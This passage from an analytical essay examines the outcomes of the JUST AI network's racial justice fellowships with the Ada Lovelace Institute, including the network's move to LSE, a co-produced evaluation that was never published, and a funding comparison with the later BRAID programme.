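Boudiaf's later writing shows how hard it is to trace the results. Re-Imagine Europe's biography of her lists a chapter, "AI Justice Matrix: The Futility of Policy Craft", which she contributed to a workshop of the Berlin arts festival Transmediale in 2022. Its subject is close to that of the fellowship, and its title suggests some impatience with policy work. But the biography does not connect the chapter with her JUST AI project or mention the Living Document.

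The policy paper is the most significant gap. The Ada Lovelace Institute had promised a "public-facing policy report" on how the fellows' work addressed racial justice, the one output meant to bring the four projects to policymakers. The plan had a weakness from the start, because Chander was supposed to incorporate the other fellows' findings in a paper due at the end of the same six months in which they were producing them. Either the others had to finish early or she had to write about unfinished work. Whether this held the paper up is not documented, but a later deadline would have been safer.

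"Who gets to write the future?" did appear on the JUST AI blog, with the subtitle "Reimagining policymaking through an anti-racist and creative practice lens". The Ada Lovelace Institute features it as both Chander's work and Squirrel Nation's. This joins the policy grant to the creative one, as the selectors had hoped when they chose projects for their synergies. The title treats policymaking as a question of who takes part in writing the rules. The blog piece is a much smaller work than the planned paper, which was to identify the main racial justice problems in British data and AI policy.

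The dates also changed. In early May 2021 Powell wrote that the fellows had spent six months developing their lab and research practice, which roughly matches the original timetable. But in November the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that the first round of fellowships would end in December 2021, eight months later than planned. It did not say why, or whether the fellows had worked throughout or received more money. Over the full 14 months, £10,000 comes to about £700 a month. The November notice gave the amount of each award as "up to £10,000", while the announcement of the winners had given it as £10,000.

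Powell had said in May that the fellows would share their "thoughts and processes" on the Institute's blog within weeks. The Institute lists only one post there that is clearly by a fellow, "Who gets to write the future?" The fellows' June panel gave all five a chance to present their work and discuss strategies for advancing racial justice in Britain and the European Union. They were also to consider how to build and sustain networks of solidarity and, with their own funding temporary, what spaces like their lab could do for research in the long term.

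## How the project ended and what was learned from it

The fellows had asked what follows temporary funding, and the same question soon applied to the whole network, which changed host in 2022 and had closed as a project by about 2023. Powell has since published her reflections. The Institute reported that it had also learned lessons, but it has not described them in detail publicly.

### From the Institute to LSE

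Few of the steps have exact dates. In November 2021 the Institute expected the fellowships to end the following month. LSE took over as host in 2022. The network launched its own website, which Powell announced in an undated post on LSE's media blog. The site was online by 2023, the date Powell and Fenwick McKelvey give for one of its pages in their article *AI policymaking as drama*, published at the end of 2024.

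The only formal notice of closure is an undated statement on the website: "While the JUST AI project has ended, our process and network continue". Powell's LSE profile lists her as director until 2023, and her article with McKelvey describes policy changes "one year after the project's close", so 2023 is the most likely year.

According to JUST AI, the network continues through the "reassemblage of its methods and members". The site offers resources for people who want to apply the network's process and gives Powell's university email address for questions. The closing statement mentions no staff, budget or planned events, so the network's survival depends on former members choosing to work together. Some evidently did for a time, as Powell's post mentions a two-day meeting called "Beyond Critique To Repair" and the appearance of Crip AI, the disability research that grew out of one working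 group, at the AI Anarchies Autumn School. It is hard to say when such work stops being part of JUST AI and becomes simply the work of people who met there.

The Ada Lovelace Institute recorded the move to LSE in a short notice on some of its old JUST AI pages. It wrote that "this pilot project" had led to a better understanding of the "challenges and approaches to funding and hosting fellowship programmes". It claimed this benefit for itself and for data and AI research and funding "globally", but gave no example of either.

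The notice gives no reason for the move, and neither do Powell's post, the network's website or the Institute's review of that year. JUST AI was called a pilot, but a pilot can end on schedule or because someone was disappointed with it. The notice covers only what the Institute learned about fellowships, not what it learned from the mapping or the working groups, which took up much of the network's effort.

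### The evaluation of the fellowships

On 15 November 2021, the Institute invited bids for an independent evaluation of what the fellowships had achieved. The evaluation was to be co-produced, meaning that people in the programme, presumably the fellows, would help to design it and carry it out.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the evaluator to examine how it had chosen and supported the fellows and how it had run the programme. It also wanted to know what difference the programme had made to the fellows' personal development, the Institute's own research, JUST AI, and wider thinking about data and AI.

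This breadth mattered because a problem at one stage can show up at another. For example, the fellowships' policy paper does not appear to be public. An evaluator counting publications would mark it as missing, but one who also looked at selection and support could ask whether six months was too short, whether £10,000 paid for enough of the author's time, or whether everyone had agreed to produce something else. The wider scope also covered the Institute's conduct, in addition to the fellows' work.

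The timetable was tight. Bidders had two weeks to submit proposals, and the Institute allowed two days to assess them. It planned interviews for 7 December, a decision by 10 December, and a start in the week of 13 December, four weeks after the advertisement. Starting then would let the evaluator reach the fellows before they dispersed. Co-production usually means that participants help decide what to ask, but the Institute had set the main questions before hiring an evaluator.

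"Independent" and "co-produced" were also somewhat in tension. The fellows knew most about the support they had received, but they had taken the Institute's money and might want to work with it again. The Institute would also be paying the evaluator. Publishing the results would have been a good safeguard, because fellows and unsuccessful applicants could then have disputed them.

A year later the Institute's director confirmed that an evaluation had taken place. Kind (2022), in *The Ada Lovelace Institute in 2022*, called it "year-long", which fits the planned start, and wrote that the Institute was working on "externalising the lessons learned". Neither a report nor an evaluator's name appears to be public. Kind's wording does not make clear whether an outside contractor or the Institute's staff did the work.

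In her review of 20 December 2022, Kind described the fellowships as coming to a close, a year after the end date in the tender. She may have meant the remaining paperwork or unfinished projects, but she didn't explain. She also mentioned two new projects led by visiting senior researchers, one on climate justice and the other on gender and AI. The Institute was therefore still bringing in outside researchers, though Kind did not connect these posts with anything learned from JUST AI.

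The promised lessons do not appear in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Strategy 2025-28* either. Its chapter on what the Institute has learned covers technology, public opinion and government. The lessons include that technologies and their social settings shape each other, and that governments' focus on growth may lead to short-sighted decisions. The chapter does not mention JUST AI or running fellowships.

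An organisation summarising seven years of work can reasonably leave out a small programme, but the strategy also commits the Institute to "open sharing of successes and failures" and criticises the lack of publicly available evaluations of AI systems. A fellowship scheme is much easier to write about openly than a company's software. Other funders would learn from even a short summary, with personal details removed, whether £10,000 was enough, what support the fellows used, and whether the selection process reached the intended people.

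### Why the work was hard to use in policy

Powell gives the most candid account of JUST AI's difficulties in the article with McKelvey, published in *(Un)Stable Diffusions*, a special issue edited by McKelvey, Redden and colleagues (2024). Powell and McKelvey compare AI policymaking to theatre. At any moment a few topics are on stage, and researchers get a hearing if they can play a part in the current scene.

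According to Powell and McKelvey, British discussion of AI in the mid-2010s focused on ethical principles. It then turned to technical questions, such as how to audit a model, and to ways of connecting ethics with what regulators could do, and by 2023 it had moved to risk and safety. JUST AI worked during this period in what they call a "collaborative, collegial, and slow-moving manner", using methods from feminist research groups to make room for disagreement. Its conversations were "bracing, contentious, and sometimes difficult to place within the policy scene".

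They add that the project's focus on systemic injustice and large-scale environmental harm "sometimes felt out of synch" with other work at the Institute. Kind's review describes some of that other work. The Institute had opened a Brussels office in 2021 and was contributing research to negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Some of its recommendations had reached the European Parliament's draft, including a way to update the list of high-risk uses. In the UK, it was giving evidence to select committees and talking to the government about a forthcoming white paper.

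A parliamentary adviser with a vote next week can use a proposed amendment to a list of high-risk systems, but can do little with a discussion of whether disabled people should be able to refuse a technology they depend on, even if the discussion is more original. Someone would first have to take the time to turn the discussion into a legal right, a duty on a supplier or a condition of public purchasing.

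Powell and McKelvey do not link this mismatch to JUST AI's change of host. They describe how the work felt from the project's side, and the Institute has published no comparable account.

They defend JUST AI by arguing that people often judge policy work by its immediate effect and ignore what it may make possible later. They note that environmental sustainability was not a direct object of policy during the project but had become one a year after it closed. Policymakers had taken up racial justice only in the narrower form of bias in software. Disability-led design and the right to refuse AI remained marginal.

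The first of these examples shows that JUST AI chose a subject that later became important, but not that the network helped to make it so. The electricity demand of data centres would have drawn attention to the environment anyway, and Powell and McKelvey name no policy or official who took the idea from the network. Despite their theatrical language, they claim only that the network's perspectives "may remain as ghosts to haunt future projects".

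This defence is also difficult to test, because a neglected idea that catches on would show the project was ahead of its time, while one that hasn't caught on may still do so later. A fairer test would look for early signs of influence, such as a regulator who attended a working group and later used its ideas, or a policy paper that cites a commission. Powell is well placed to supply such examples, and the article would have been stronger with one.

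### Supporting groups that show no quick results

Powell's 2025 article, *Four ways to feminist research praxis*, draws on JUST AI, feminist thought and disability studies to describe ways of doing research on technology policy. ("Praxis" is practice guided by theory.) Its abstract gives three recommendations for people who want to transform that work.

One is greater reflexivity, which means that researchers examine how their own position affects what they study and find. JUST AI tried to encourage this with an online survey that asked people how funding affected what they published. Reflection takes little effort, but it can leave everything else unchanged. For example, a researcher may recognise that a technology company's grant has shaped her work but still need the money.

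Powell also recommends networking that directs resources to less-connected people, a more practical proposal because ordinary networking tends to do the opposite. If a conference organiser asks each speaker to suggest another, the invitations go to people the first speakers already know. A network can correct for this by setting aside money for people outside the circle, as JUST AI did with its fellowships, but the support has to continue. Someone who receives one grant and one set of introductions may be nearly as isolated as before once the money stops.

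Her third recommendation is to establish and sustain "radical groupings and relationships" that produce accessible futures, even without short-term benefits. This makes sense because trust between, say, disability activists and engineers takes time to build, and a funder who withdraws after a year may pay for building it but miss the results. Keeping a group going is also cheaper than starting again. If twelve people met four times a year and each meeting cost £100 a head, the annual bill would be £4,800, less than half of one racial justice fellowship.

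AHRC, however, spends public money and has to choose between applicants. It may be unable to tell a group that will matter in ten years from one that never will. If a lack of results does not count against a group, AHRC needs some other reason to stop funding it, or it will keep supporting whichever groups it happened to choose first.

The two positions can be reconciled if the funder looks for earlier and smaller signs. It could ask whether people still attend after their payment ends, whether newcomers join, whether members have started work together they would not have done alone, and whether people who had few contacts now have more. None of this requires a change in the law within a year. The Institute asked some of the right questions in its tender, including how the programme had affected the fellows' development, so the unpublished evaluation may contain some of the best evidence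 for or against Powell's case.

### BRAID, the larger programme that followed

AHRC later invested far more in the field. In May 2022 it selected the Institute as partner for a new programme, Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Funding opportunity* (2022). The programme later became Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID). AHRC and the Institute kept working together, whatever the reason for JUST AI's change of host that year.

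AHRC appointed two Edinburgh professors, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, to direct the programme. The Centre for Technomoral Futures, which Vallor also directed, announced the appointments. Vallor had spoken on JUST AI's 2021 panel about ethics in practice. The BBC later joined the programme as a partner.

Published budgets for BRAID grew quickly, partly because they cover different things. AHRC's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2022) gives £3.5 million for core activities, including a protected sum for the Institute, with more money reserved for later funding calls. In the trade press, Robotics and Innovation's *Major AI ethics programme launched in UK first* gives £8.5 million for the whole programme. The eventual total was £15.9 million over six years, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Research initiative to build collaborative and creative AI futures*. JUST AI began with a term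 of one year, whereas BRAID runs from October 2022 to May 2029 according to UKRI's *Area of investment and support*, or ends in November 2028 according to Design Informatics' *Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID)*.

The budgets of JUST AI and BRAID can't be fully compared because JUST AI's main grant is not public, but their fellowships allow a closer comparison. Edinburgh Innovations announced 17 BRAID fellows under the £2.4 million scheme.

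| | JUST AI racial justice fellowships | BRAID fellowships, first announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Total funding | £40,000 | £2.4 million |
| Number of awards | 4, held by five people | 17 |
| Average per award | £10,000 | About £141,000 |
| Who was eligible or appointed | Open to people without a degree or institution | Researchers from UK universities |
| Link with an outside organisation | Affiliation with the Institute | A partner organisation for each fellow |

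The BRAID average is calculated as if all the money went to the fellows, so the true figure may be lower, but the gap is still very large. BRAID also spent £2.2 million on ten six-month projects on responsible AI in areas such as policing and education. On average, each cost more than five times JUST AI's entire fellowship fund. By October 2026, UKRI counted 25 BRAID fellowships.

Larger awards would have solved the most obvious problem with the £10,000 grants, which paid for only part of a person's time. But BRAID drew its fellows from universities, while JUST AI had opened its competition to people outside them. If the Institute had passed on both lessons from JUST AI's fellowships, one might expect BRAID's to pay properly and also admit community organisers and independent artists. BRAID did involve some artists outside its fellowships, commissioning seven works that it exhibited in Edinburgh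 in August 2025.

The clearest claim that BRAID learned from JUST AI comes from Kind, who was pleased to see the experiences of the network and its fellowships "translate into" the new programme, though she did not name anything in its design that came from them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Ada background and role in AI ecosystem programme* (2022) claims more broadly that the Institute had shaped AHRC's approach to AI ethics and helped ensure that its funding would be interdisciplinary and aimed at policy and practice. AHRC expected the Institute to have a "strategic decision-making role" alongside the director, so the Institute's staff were well placed to apply what they had learned.

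BRAID's structure is consistent with some learning from JUST AI. A university leads it and the Institute is a partner, which is closer to JUST AI's arrangement after the move to LSE than before. But universities often lead large research programmes, and standard fellowships routinely cost far more than £10,000. In its description of BRAID, UKRI says the programme aims to learn from "the first wave of responsible AI work" but does not mention JUST AI. The documented connections are a shared funder, a shared partner and Kind's general statement.

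Powell has reservations about the direction AHRC took. In their article, Powell and McKelvey cite BRAID as an example of large-scale funding that puts the arts and humanities "in service to, rather than critical of innovation". Their criticism finds some support in UKRI's stated hope that the research will help produce technology that "businesses will adopt".

The criticism is too sweeping if it means that BRAID's researchers cannot be critical. Their partners have included Ofsted, the English schools inspectorate, as well as Microsoft. A fellow inside an organisation may also find faults that an outsider would miss. But needing a partner limits the questions a fellow can start from. One of JUST AI's fellows set out to challenge the suspicion built into how Britain sorts visa applications. A researcher who needed the Home Office's agreement before starting would probably have had to propose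 something milder.
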